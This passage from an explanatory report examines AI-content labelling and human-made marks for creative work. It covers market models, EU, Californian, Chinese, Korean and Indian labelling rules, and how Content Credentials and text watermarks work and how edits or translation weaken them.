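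All of this assumes that buyers value human work more. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experimental market for games in which they didn't. Players couldn't tell the two kinds apart, giving AI games a 59.3% chance of being AI-made and human games a 58.2% chance. When the experimenters revealed who had designed each game, players still preferred the AI games and were willing to pay about as much as before. In a market like that, neither an AI label nor a human-made mark changes what sellers earn. Games may be unusual, since players judge them mostly by playing them. The experiments on art that McGurk and Khachaturov cite found that people value work more when they believe a person made it. Anyone planning a mark should first find out whether buyers in their market value human work more.

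### Four routes to a label

**Law.** A law can bind all sellers at once, so sellers who disclose their use of AI don't lose customers to competitors who hide it. The EU's labelling duties are the clearest example. The labels still have to be designed, and *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) advised an EU working group on notices that would mean something to people without overwhelming them. Laws also cover only what legislators choose to include. The EU's rule on text doesn't cover novels, so it doesn't help the market in the example.

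Platforms can set labeling rules faster than legislators can, and they control the uploaded files and the accounts. Meta and YouTube require labels on some AI-generated content, while X, Reddit and Bluesky have no general rule requiring them. *How to Disclose?* (2026) studies a crowdfunding site that requires people raising money to say specifically how they use AI.

*Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines a digital art platform that tried two ways of labelling AI works. Evasion fell when the platform first told artists to disclose AI use. It rose again when the platform began to label AI works automatically from the metadata in uploaded files, because artists learned what the system checked and worked around it. Unlabelled works got more attention and more sales because buyers had started to treat a missing label as a good sign, which also made it more profitable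 to avoid one.

Cara, a portfolio site for artists, prohibits AI-generated work, so having a page there also works as a kind of human-made mark.

The Authors Guild's Human Authored scheme is the obvious example of a label run by a trade body. Authors who aren't members pay $10 a title. The Guild limits how many new titles an author can register in a year, and readers can look up any registration in a public database. For a book that sells 1,000 copies, the fee is one cent a copy, which is very low for honest and dishonest authors alike, so nearly all of the deterrent comes from the contract and the trademark. The Guild argues that the risks of misuse will "most certainly" offset any benefit. That depends on how often someone notices, and the Guild relies partly on authors and readers to report suspicious books.

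A single seller needs no committee, fee or permission to promise not to use AI. Dove, the soap brand, has pledged not to use AI in place of real bodies, according to Woodbridge and O'Hare. Such a pledge is Akerlof's brand-name remedy, and it works best for a seller with a lot to lose and many people who could expose it, such as models, photographers and agencies. The same promise from an unknown novelist who works alone is worth much less.

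### When a platform gains from a disclosure rule

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents the most useful formal model of AI disclosure so far. It examines when a platform should require creators to disclose AI use instead of only labelling what its detector catches.

Each creator makes one piece of content and picks one of three options. Human-made content has quality 1 and costs c to make. AI content has quality v and costs a fraction δ of c. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue, which is proportional to quality. Audiences value labelled AI content at only a fraction a of its quality, and a varies from one creator to the next, since some audiences mind AI much more than others. The detector is right with probability β. A creator caught hiding AI use pays a penalty p, and her audience discounts her work by a further factor k. The profits are:

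- **Working by hand:** (1 − r) − c
- **Using AI and disclosing it:** (1 − r)av − δc
- **Using AI and hiding it:** (1 − r)[β(akv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

Creators work by hand when their audiences hate AI, and disclose their AI use when their audiences barely mind it. Creators whose audiences fall in between are tempted to use AI and hide it.

The paper's illustrations use a 30% commission, a detector that is right 60% of the time, k = 0.8 and c = 0.5. The figures below also assume that AI content is as good as human content and costs half as much. Without a disclosure rule, about 60% of creators use AI. With a rule but no penalty, 51% work by hand, 26% hide their AI use and 23% disclose it. A penalty of about 11% of what a human-made piece earns is enough to stop the hiding. With that penalty, 64% work by hand and 36% use AI openly. The platform earns about 5% more than it would without the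 rule, and creators together earn about 11% less.

Wu and colleagues prove that a disclosure rule always lowers creators' total profit, and that it helps the platform only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. With the numbers above, the platform starts to do better without the rule when AI content is somewhere between 35% and 40% better than human content. As AI improves, the best penalty for the platform falls from strict to moderate to zero. So platforms that require labels now may well lose interest in enforcing them, which is a fairly strong reason not to rely on platform rules alone.

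A large gap in the model is that its audiences never become suspicious of unlabelled content, however much hidden AI there is, so neither Akerlof's argument nor Milgrom's applies. The art platform's buyers, by contrast, clearly did change how they read a missing label. The model also assumes that human creators can appeal against a wrong label for free, and it gives them no human-made mark to buy. I expect a version with suspicious audiences would make disclosure rules look better for human creators, since hidden AI would then cost them money, but nobody seems to have worked it out.

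### "Labeling human-authored books seems backwards"

In its FAQ, the Authors Guild largely agrees with the objection that AI-generated books should be the ones with labels. It says that books with significant AI-generated text should carry a label, and that it has been campaigning since 2023 for laws and retailer rules to require one. Its members wanted a way to distinguish their work in the meantime.

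This is a good practical answer, because a writers' association can't force an AI seller to disclose anything but can give its own members a logo. The objection still has some force, because authors who did nothing to cause the confusion pay the $1 in the example. Non-GMO food labels raise a similar problem, since the makers who avoided GMO ingredients pay to say so.

The more serious harm is to human authors who don't have the mark. If the mark succeeds, readers will start to assume that unmarked books are AI-made, and a $10 book will sell for $4 because its author didn't know about the scheme, couldn't afford it or lived somewhere it didn't operate. *Labelling Human Work in the Face of the AI Flow* (2026) reports this worry from countries in the Global South, where outsiders may set the standards and verification services may be hard to get. A low fee and wide eligibility make the mark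 easier for human authors to get, but they also make it easier for cheats to get.

Another answer is to label everything. The Center for Data Innovation's *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024) opposed mandatory labels for AI content alone and proposed voluntary ones for all online content, through standards such as C2PA. That would remove the unfairness, but a voluntary system has the same incentive problem, since sellers who profit from passing off AI content as human-made will leave the label off.

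### If AI labels became complete

Suppose that half of all books are AI-made and a law gets 80% of those labelled. Out of 100 books, 40 now carry an AI label, and 50 of the 60 without one are human-made. Unlabelled books sell for $9, which is also what an author keeps if she pays $1 for a human-made mark and sells at $10. Once more than 80% of AI books are labelled, the mark no longer pays for itself. If every AI book were labelled and no human-made book were, the mark would not raise the price at all.

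A human-made certificate would still be useful in real markets, and one use is to defend people against wrong labels. In 2026, YouTube's automated system labelled *Tiny Grandma*, a handmade stop-motion film, as AI-generated, and Woodbridge and O'Hare report that the video went viral because of the mistake. A creator with a certificate, and the working records behind it, can show them as evidence when that happens.

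A human-made mark can also be stricter than the law. Labelling laws deliberately exempt some AI-made content, such as novels, so even full compliance doesn't help readers who want to know how that content was made. Unlabelled content can also be false even when all AI content is labelled. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI images made people more likely to believe false claims accompanying human-made images.

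Work made partly by people and partly by AI is the hardest case for both kinds of label. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues that an "AI-generated" label can't show how much AI contributed or in what way. A "human-made" label has the same weakness unless the scheme specifies which uses of AI it permits. McGurk and Khachaturov would replace the yes-or-no claim with a record of who made the final judgement, who is liable, and which stages of the work AI did. Such a record would be useful even if all AI-generated work were labelled, because it would include information that the label doesn't.

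## What the law requires to be marked

A human-made mark is most useful where the law doesn't require AI work to be labelled, so anyone planning one needs to know what the law covers. In the EU, the legal duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Two of its four duties have little to do with published work. They require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and when software is reading their emotions or sorting them by physical traits. The other two cover content. Article 50(2) requires providers to add machine-readable marks, and Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes and certain texts.

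The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed interpretation of these duties. They aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But they contain dozens of worked examples, and national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

### Provider, deployer or neither

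A company is a provider if it develops a generative system, or has someone develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name. A Brazilian company that offers a free generative app in the EU is a provider, and so is a firm that retrains another company's image generator and releases the result there under its own brand. A firm that uses the same generator unchanged for its own work is a deployer.

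The deployer is whoever decides to use AI and how to use it. If a drinks company orders an advertisement and leaves the production methods to its agency, the agency is the deployer. A publisher that has freelancers run an AI tool under its control remains the deployer. An organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a film studio builds its own generator and makes deepfakes with it. The duties also apply to deployers outside the EU who direct their work at people inside it, and posting a deepfake on the open internet counts as doing so.

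Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are neither providers nor deployers under the AI Act. The European Commission encourages them to keep marks intact, but Article 50 doesn't make them liable if they don't. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video among the steps the largest platforms can take to reduce risks, whether or not AI made the content.

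### What the provider has to mark

The provider's duty covers sound, pictures, video and text, including material that mixes AI output with human work. It does not cover computer code, very short text such as captions, messages between machines, or intermediate steps in a production process.

The law also exempts standard editing and any output that doesn't substantially change what the user put in. Both exemptions depend largely on whether the tool changed the meaning, style or intent of the content. Correcting spelling, reducing noise, removing dust spots and colouring a black-and-white picture don't need a mark. Summarising a text, rewriting it in a different style, swapping a face or reshaping a body does need one. The European Commission treats machine translation as exempt. That is generous, since a translator makes choices about style in every sentence, and it means the law doesn't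 help readers find out whether a person translated a novel.

For everything else, the European Commission's code of practice normally requires both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 150 English words. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark the text its Claude models write.

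Under the guidelines, a mark that nobody can detect doesn't satisfy the Act, so signatories must offer a tool that recognises their own marks. The tool has to be free, although companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very many requests. For plain text, where watermarks are less reliable, signatories can limit the tool to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. An ordinary reader who suspects a novel is AI-generated may therefore have no official way to check.

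Because of the transition period for older systems, a chapter that one of them generated in October can lawfully have no watermark at all.

### What the deployer has to label

The EU's definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. It refers to "existing" people, places or events, which the European Commission interprets to include anything that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic portrait of an invented person can therefore be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't.

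Whether content falsely appears authentic depends on its audience, not on the deployer's intentions. A video may meet this test if children or elderly people will foreseeably see it and some of them would take it for real. An advertisement can show a real car against an AI-generated mountain road without a label, provided the picture doesn't mislead buyers about the car. If AI makes the car look better than it is, the picture counts as a deepfake.

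People must be able to notice the label without clicking, no later than when they first see or hear the content. A line in the terms of use doesn't count. Under the code, the main element of a visual label is the letters "AI". Signatories can design their own label or use the EU's free icon. The code sets no minimum size and suggests placing the label somewhere such as the top right corner. On a video, the label appears at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. Audio gets a short spoken disclaimer at the start, plus a visual label if the listener has a screen.

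The European Commission reports that people tested in several member states noticed all the icon designs, but that designs with a clear word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and significantly clearer. That is a reason to avoid the icon's third version, which has only the letters "AI", unless there is text next to it.

Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, but an AI-written text on a matter of public interest needs one if it is published after that date, even if AI wrote it in July.

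### The artistic and editorial exemptions

If a deepfake appears in an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer still has to disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Under the code, a cinema can put the notice on the ticket or at the entrance, and a record company can put it on the packaging. The guidelines give the example of a film with a digitally de-aged actor, the kind of edit that Britain's producers told their government would be impractical to label. If a work is partly creative and partly informative, the normal rules apply.

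The exemption for text under editorial responsibility has conditions. A person must review the text and check its facts. Checking only the grammar isn't enough, and neither is a review by a second AI system. If someone uses AI to rework the text after the editor has approved it, the exemption lapses. The publisher must also make the contact details of the responsible person or organisation easy to find.

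Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that names who is responsible and describes the staff and procedures for review, but they don't have to document each review. This makes the exemption easy for honest publishers to use, but it also makes abuse hard to prove, because outsiders can't tell whether an editor checked an article carefully or approved it unread.

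### Four cases

When an author drafts a novel with a chatbot, the chatbot's provider has to watermark the text. The author is a deployer if she writes professionally, but she doesn't have to label the book, because the European Commission gives AI-generated fantasy novels as an example of text that the labelling duty doesn't cover. The Commission says an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change does need a label if no competent person has reviewed it. An audiobook of the novel can use AI voices for its characters without a label as long as listeners aren't deceived about who is narrating.

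**An AI-written news item.** If a website publishes a chatbot's report on a council meeting without review, it must label the report at the top, for example near the headline. The report needs no label if an editor checks the facts and the publisher takes responsibility. The same rules apply to an AI-written summary of a human reporter's article, even if people think of the summary as part of the original. If the site also has AI read the item aloud in a cloned version of a presenter's voice, the editor's approval of the text doesn't exempt the audio.

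**A synthetic voice in an advertisement.** A cloned celebrity voice is a deepfake, and a radio advertisement that uses one has to begin with a spoken disclaimer. A three-second disclaimer would take up a tenth of a 30-second slot, so agencies have a good reason to hire the celebrity or use an obviously artificial voice. The rule is less clear for a realistic voice that belongs to no real person. Under the guidelines, invented but realistic people count as "persons", and it matters whether the content suggests that real people were involved when they weren't. An invented customer who praises a mattress therefore probably needs a label. A talking mouse doesn't need one, and a neutral voice that reads out a shop's opening hours may not either, since few listeners would be misled about anything that matters to them.

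Correcting a photograph's colours or removing dust from it requires neither a machine-readable mark nor a visible label. Removing a passer-by from the background of a wedding picture is usually too minor to make it a deepfake, but the same edit to a news photograph can make it one. If a magazine uses AI to reshape a model's body, the tool's provider must add a machine-readable mark. Whether the magazine must also add a visible label depends on how far the change misleads readers, and the guidelines treat "cosmetic adjustments" as minor. A fashion picture could therefore contain a hidden mark showing that AI altered it but have no visible label.

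| Case | Machine-readable mark from the provider | Label people can see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel drafted with a chatbot | Yes, a watermark | No |
| AI news item that nobody reviewed | Yes, a watermark | Yes, at the top |
| AI news item that an editor checked | Yes, a watermark | No |
| Advertisement with a cloned celebrity voice | Yes | Yes, spoken at the start |
| Photograph with corrected colours | No | No |
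| Fashion photograph with a reshaped body | Yes | Depends on whether it misleads |

The novel, the edited news item and the colour-corrected photograph all reach the public without a visible label. A newspaper written entirely by its reporters therefore looks the same as one whose editors check a chatbot's copy. Voluntary marks can be useful in these cases, but consumer and trademark law, not Article 50, covers false use of them.

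### Who signed the code and what they get

The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. About half of the July signatories were small or recent companies.

The providers include most of the large model makers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Midjourney and xAI, which all offer image generators, weren't on the November list. Adobe's absence is surprising because it supports Content Credentials and automatic labels, but it may be meeting the same standard without signing, which the Act allows.

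The deployers are more varied and include advertising agencies, Greek and Lithuanian news sites, Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed only the providers' section.

Signing the code mainly makes it easier to show compliance, though it doesn't prove it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate, and authorities will check whether signatories follow it instead of assessing their methods from scratch. They can also count it in a signatory's favour when they set a fine. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and the Commission wants them to compare their measures with the code's and explain the differences. Signatories that opt out of part of the code lose the benefit for that part. For a small publisher that labels a few deepfakes a year,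 the code is probably most useful as a set of instructions, which the publisher can follow without signing.

### What a breach can cost

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a publisher with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

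A label doesn't make illegal content legal. Since 2 December, the AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

### California: hidden marks, and nothing for text

California's AI Transparency Act became operative on the same day as Article 50, after the California Legislature delayed it from 1 January 2026. According to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that wrote the EU's marking rules said the Californian law was "instrumental" in their negotiations.

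The two laws are similar for providers but very different for everyone else. According to TechInformed, the Californian duties apply to publicly accessible generative systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated pictures, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier, as far as is feasible. They must also offer a free tool that detects their own content and let users add a visible label. Text needs no mark. These duties include no equivalent of Article 50(4), so an advertiser who clones a celebrity's voice doesn't have to add a label under this Act, though other laws may restrict the cloning.

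The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider that ignored one duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is small for a company the size of Google but could be serious for one that barely passes the million-user threshold.

In January 2027, California's requirements will extend to large online platforms, which the National Law Review describes as those with more than two million unique monthly users. These platforms will have to detect provenance data in the content they carry and let users inspect it. Requirements for sites that offer generative models for download begin at the same time, and those for makers of cameras and recorders begin in 2028. California will therefore regulate platforms that Article 50 does not cover, although users will have to look for the provenance information themselves.

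Legislators have already proposed changes. Senate Bill 1000 would extend the law to small providers by dropping the million-user threshold, and would remove the optional visible label. On 10 August it was awaiting an Assembly vote that needed a two-thirds majority. The California State Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026) would let platforms offer provenance data as a separate download, but forbid them from knowingly stripping it from files that users download.

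### China: visible labels and platform checks

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, go furthest. They require both a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata identifying the service that made the content. The accompanying national standard requires the height of lettering on a picture to be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side, or 54 pixels on a picture 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high. The EU's code requires only that people can notice and read the label.

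The larger difference is that Chinese platforms have to check what people upload. If the metadata shows that AI made a file, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata doesn't show this but the uploader declares AI use, the label says the content may be AI-generated. If there is no such metadata or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. This wording is more honest than a single label because it shows viewers how strong the evidence is. It also gives platforms a reason to guess, and a human artist whose work is marked "suspected" has to dispute the detector's result.

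China's measures have no equivalent of the EU's exemption for edited news, and they don't exempt fiction. A provider can supply a file without the visible label if the user asks, but it has to make the user responsible for labelling and keep a record for at least six months. People who post AI-generated content online have to declare it, so an AI-drafted novel on a Chinese reading site should have a visible label. A Chinese novelist therefore gains less from a human-made mark than a European novelist does, at least where platforms enforce the rules.

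### South Korea, India and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell users about it in advance and to indicate that the output is AI-generated. Realistic fakes must carry a clear notice. As in the EU, artistic works can carry the notice in a way that doesn't interfere with them. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a book has no duty to label it, because the duty falls on the businesses that offer AI products and services. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

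India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people make synthetic audio or video must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent provenance data. Large social media companies must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label anything synthetic. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled material risks losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts, which is probably a stronger deterrent than a fine. The government dropped an earlier proposal that the label cover at least 10% of the picture. The rules exempt routine editing and don't cover plain text.

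Britain still has no labelling law, only a taskforce, whose interim report the Commons culture committee asked about in October. British companies that direct deepfakes or AI-written news at EU readers have to follow Article 50 of the EU AI Act.

| Law | In force since | Who must add a label people can see or hear | Visible label on an AI-drafted novel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Professional users of AI, for deepfakes and some text | No |
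| California, AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Nobody, though large providers must offer the option | No |
| China, labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services, uploaders and platforms | Yes, if someone posts it online |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Businesses that offer AI, for realistic fakes | No duty on the author |
| India, intermediary rules | 20 February 2026 | Services that make synthetic media, and large platforms | No |

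### Enforcement so far

China has published the largest enforcement figures. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse in spring 2025, before the labelling measures took effect, it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed about 960,000 items and acted against some 3,700 accounts. In February 2026 it announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a drive against unlabelled AI content.

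That is about 40 items for each account, which suggests that the regulator was mainly pursuing accounts that post in bulk. It was also looking for fabricated news and impersonations of public figures. Posting an unlabelled AI landscape breaks the same rule, but the campaign figures are little help in estimating the risk of being caught for it. They also don't show what share of AI content is labelled, and a rise in removals could mean better policing or more cheating.

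The EU and California have had much less time. Article 50's rules on visible labels are four months old, and providers of older systems have had to mark their output only since 2 December. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the EU duties, while the Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems that run on the provider's own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model. Anyone can complain to these authorities, including a voice actor who hears an unlabelled clone in an advertisement. In California only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for the penalty.

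## How machine-readable marks work and fail

AI companies that serve the EU now have to mark most of what their systems generate. Software can sometimes show that AI was involved in making a picture or a book, but it is much worse at showing that a work was made without AI.

### Content Credentials, step by step

Take the photographer of the flooded street again. When she presses the shutter, a camera that supports Content Credentials goes through these steps:

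1. It writes a short record of which device took the picture and when.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, which is a short code that depends on all of the picture's data, and adds it to the record. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash, so the record fits only this picture.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. Software that has the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the record since.
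4. It attaches a certificate that names the key's owner. Anyone can create a key and pose as a camera company, so the software also looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

The editing program that adds the stranded car repeats the process. It records the AI edit, computes a new hash because the picture has changed, and signs with its own key. It also keeps the camera's record, so a picture editor at another newspaper can trace the file back to the camera.

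A valid record proves that a trusted signer's device or program made the statements in it about this exact file. For a photograph, that is probably the best technical evidence that it came from a camera and not a generator. But a camera signs a photo of a staged flood the same way it signs a photo of a real one, and the evidence is reliable only if the signer's security is. The internet lawyer Lilian Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, mentions a case in which someone had already hacked the standard on high-end phones.

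A missing record proves almost nothing, because many cameras don't write one and ordinary handling can destroy those that exist. Uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format can all strip or break the record, according to OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). After a genuine photo has passed between a few phones, software may be unable to tell it from a generated picture that has lost its record. A record that no longer matches its picture doesn't prove fakery either, since someone may have cropped the picture in an old program.

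For this reason the EU's code of practice normally calls for a watermark as well. In an image, a watermark can be tiny changes to the pixels or a pattern in the random noise from which the generator starts. It holds much less information than a signed record, but it is more likely to survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) adds that software can use a surviving watermark to find a record that the file has lost.

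OpenAI puts both marks on its images but only a watermark on its audio. The watermark is SynthID, which Google developed. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as other partners.

### A text watermark in numbers

Plain text can't hold metadata, so its mark has to be in the words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes an early scheme that is the easiest to follow. Google and Anthropic now use a different one, but most of the arithmetic still applies.

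A language model writes one token at a time, and a token can be treated here as a word. Before each word, the program feeds the previous word into a random-number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. The program then makes the favoured words somewhat more likely. After "the river burst its", the model will write "banks" whichever half it is in, because no other word is nearly as likely. After "the water was", the words "brown", "murky" and "dirty" may be about equally likely, so the split affects which one it writes. Anyone who knows the procedure can rebuild every split from the text, without access to the model, and count the favoured words.

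A person who has never heard of the scheme will use favoured words about half the time, or about 100 times in 200 words. The standard deviation is the same as for 200 coin tosses, √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. Suppose the count is 130. The z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would give, is

z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which requires 129 favoured words out of 200. Human text would reach it by chance about three times in 100,000. Their own watermark was much stronger than the one in this example, with an average of about 160 favoured tokens in each 200-token passage, and the test caught 98.4% of those passages. It mostly missed predictable ones, such as text the model had memorised, where the program had few real choices to influence.

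The score depends on the length of the text as well as the share of favoured words. If a share p of T words is favoured, the score is z = (2p − 1)√T. A text needs about 180 words to reach the threshold if 65% of them are favoured, as in the example, and 45 words if 80% are.

Replacing a word weakens the signal in two places. The new word has only an even chance of being favoured, and so does the word after it, because that word's split depended on the one replaced. If someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, only about 56% of the words (¾ × ¾) still carry the signal, and the expected count of favoured words falls from 130 to about 117. Translation replaces every word, so the count falls to what chance would give.

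| Text, starting with 65% favoured words | Words | Expected favoured words | z | Reaches 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 200 | 130 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Short extract | 50 | 32.5 | 2.1 | No |
| A quarter of the words replaced | 200 | 117 | 2.4 | No |
| Translation | 200 | 100 | 0 | No |

If the split depended on the previous four words instead of one, editing would remove more of the signal. A word would keep its signal only if it and the four words before it survived, which would be true of 24% of words after the same edit. But a short context also has a drawback, because short phrases repeat. If "Obama" happens to be favoured after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name 40 times gets 40 favoured words from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using a longer context or counting each repeated phrase only once.

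### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use

Google and Anthropic use versions of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces the approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Unlike the 2023 scheme, which makes some words more likely, this approach keeps the model's word probabilities the same and changes only the source of the randomness used to choose among them.

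In a simple version, the model draws two candidates for the next word using its normal odds. After Anthropic's example phrase, "The weather today was cold and", these might be "overcast" and "grey". A secret key, combined with the few words before, gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Over many different contexts, each word comes up as often as it would have anyway. But when the candidates differ, the winner has a score of 1 three times in four instead of half the time, and someone with the key can detect the surplus of 1s. The real system runs several such rounds. If both candidates are the same word, as they nearly always will be after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the winner's score is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and there is no signal.

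The technology writer John Gruber, quoted in Keyvan's *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (2026), objected that it is unacceptable for a writing tool to "sacrifice an iota of clarity" for the sake of hidden clues. His complaint is reasonable for a scheme that pushes a model towards certain words, but weaker for SynthID-Text. Anthropic cites a test in which Google DeepMind gave watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found that the watermark made no significant difference to their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Uuk, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, has said that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the code exempts. The evidence for literary prose is thinner, because people rating a chatbot's answers may not notice what a novelist would.

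Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for current Claude models and older ones back to Claude Opus 3, although some older models may not carry the mark reliably under certain settings. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Claude also attaches Content Credentials to the image files it makes, and anyone can check those with a free tool.

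OpenAI developed a text watermark, textGrain, and introduced it first for users in the EU, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. It catches 17% after a quarter of the words have been changed.

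An 80,000-word novel contains 400 passages of 200 words. At a 1% false-alarm rate, about four of those passages would test positive even if a person wrote the entire book. Someone who tested every passage and published the worst result could make almost any novelist appear to have used AI. A fair test would score the whole text once or use a much stricter threshold for each passage.

### How well the marks work in practice

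Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU duty applied. They made at least two images with each system and searched the files, the documentation and any public code for marks. Only 19 of the 50, or 38%, marked their output. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models on their own sites did so, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems, which included phone apps built on somebody else's model. Many systems that relied on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs showed no trace of the watermark those developers use.

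The true share may have been somewhat higher, because the researchers could find only watermarks with a published detection method. It has probably risen since August, at least among companies that European regulators can easily reach. The makers of obscure phone apps face less risk of enforcement.

A mark is of little use to the public without a detector. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They chose companies with enough traffic to be covered by California's law, which requires a free detector, and left out Anthropic because Claude doesn't generate photorealistic images or video. Seven companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one detector recognised all the images from its own company's generator.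 This is a poor result, since a company's own mark should be the easiest for its detector to read, though it dates from the first weeks of the new rules.

Text detection is further behind. Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (EUobserver, 2 December) that large technology companies were struggling to give people a way to check whether their tools had generated a text. Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, said he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

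The EU's code lets companies limit access to their text detectors to vetted organisations. Anthropic does this, though some business customers also have access, so a novelist whom readers accuse of using Claude can't test her own book. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also describes a phased approach that starts with researchers. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, points out in its guide *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that nobody can independently confirm a result, because only the company that holds the key can run its test.

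Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a company watermarks its text at all. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied ten versions of a published test to a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked, and found no sign of a watermark. The test repeatedly asked the model to copy a string of digits and then choose one of four words, because a watermark should make the choice depend on the digits in a consistent way.

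Experiments on an open model with a known watermark showed how such a test can fail to detect it. To avoid repetition, some watermarks switch off for word sequences that have already appeared. If the program counts sequences in the prompt, the watermark is off where the test checks for it.

A redesigned test found a large effect in Claude Fable 5.1 and none in two models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. Anthropic later marked the other two models, and one of them then showed an effect of the same size. So Anthropic is probably doing what it says. Demanding the key would be much simpler for a regulator than repeating this work for every company.

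Marks are harder to check when each company uses its own key. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that each host the same open model and mark its output with a different key. A reader who wanted to check a suspicious post would have to run it through a hundred detectors, which is tedious and raises the chance of a false alarm. If each detector independently flags 1% of human text by mistake, a human-written post has a 63% chance of being flagged by at least one. Companies that share a marking technology can still have this problem. OpenAI uses Google's SynthID for images, but OpenAI's public checker looks for marks from OpenAI.

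### The dispute over Claude's watermark

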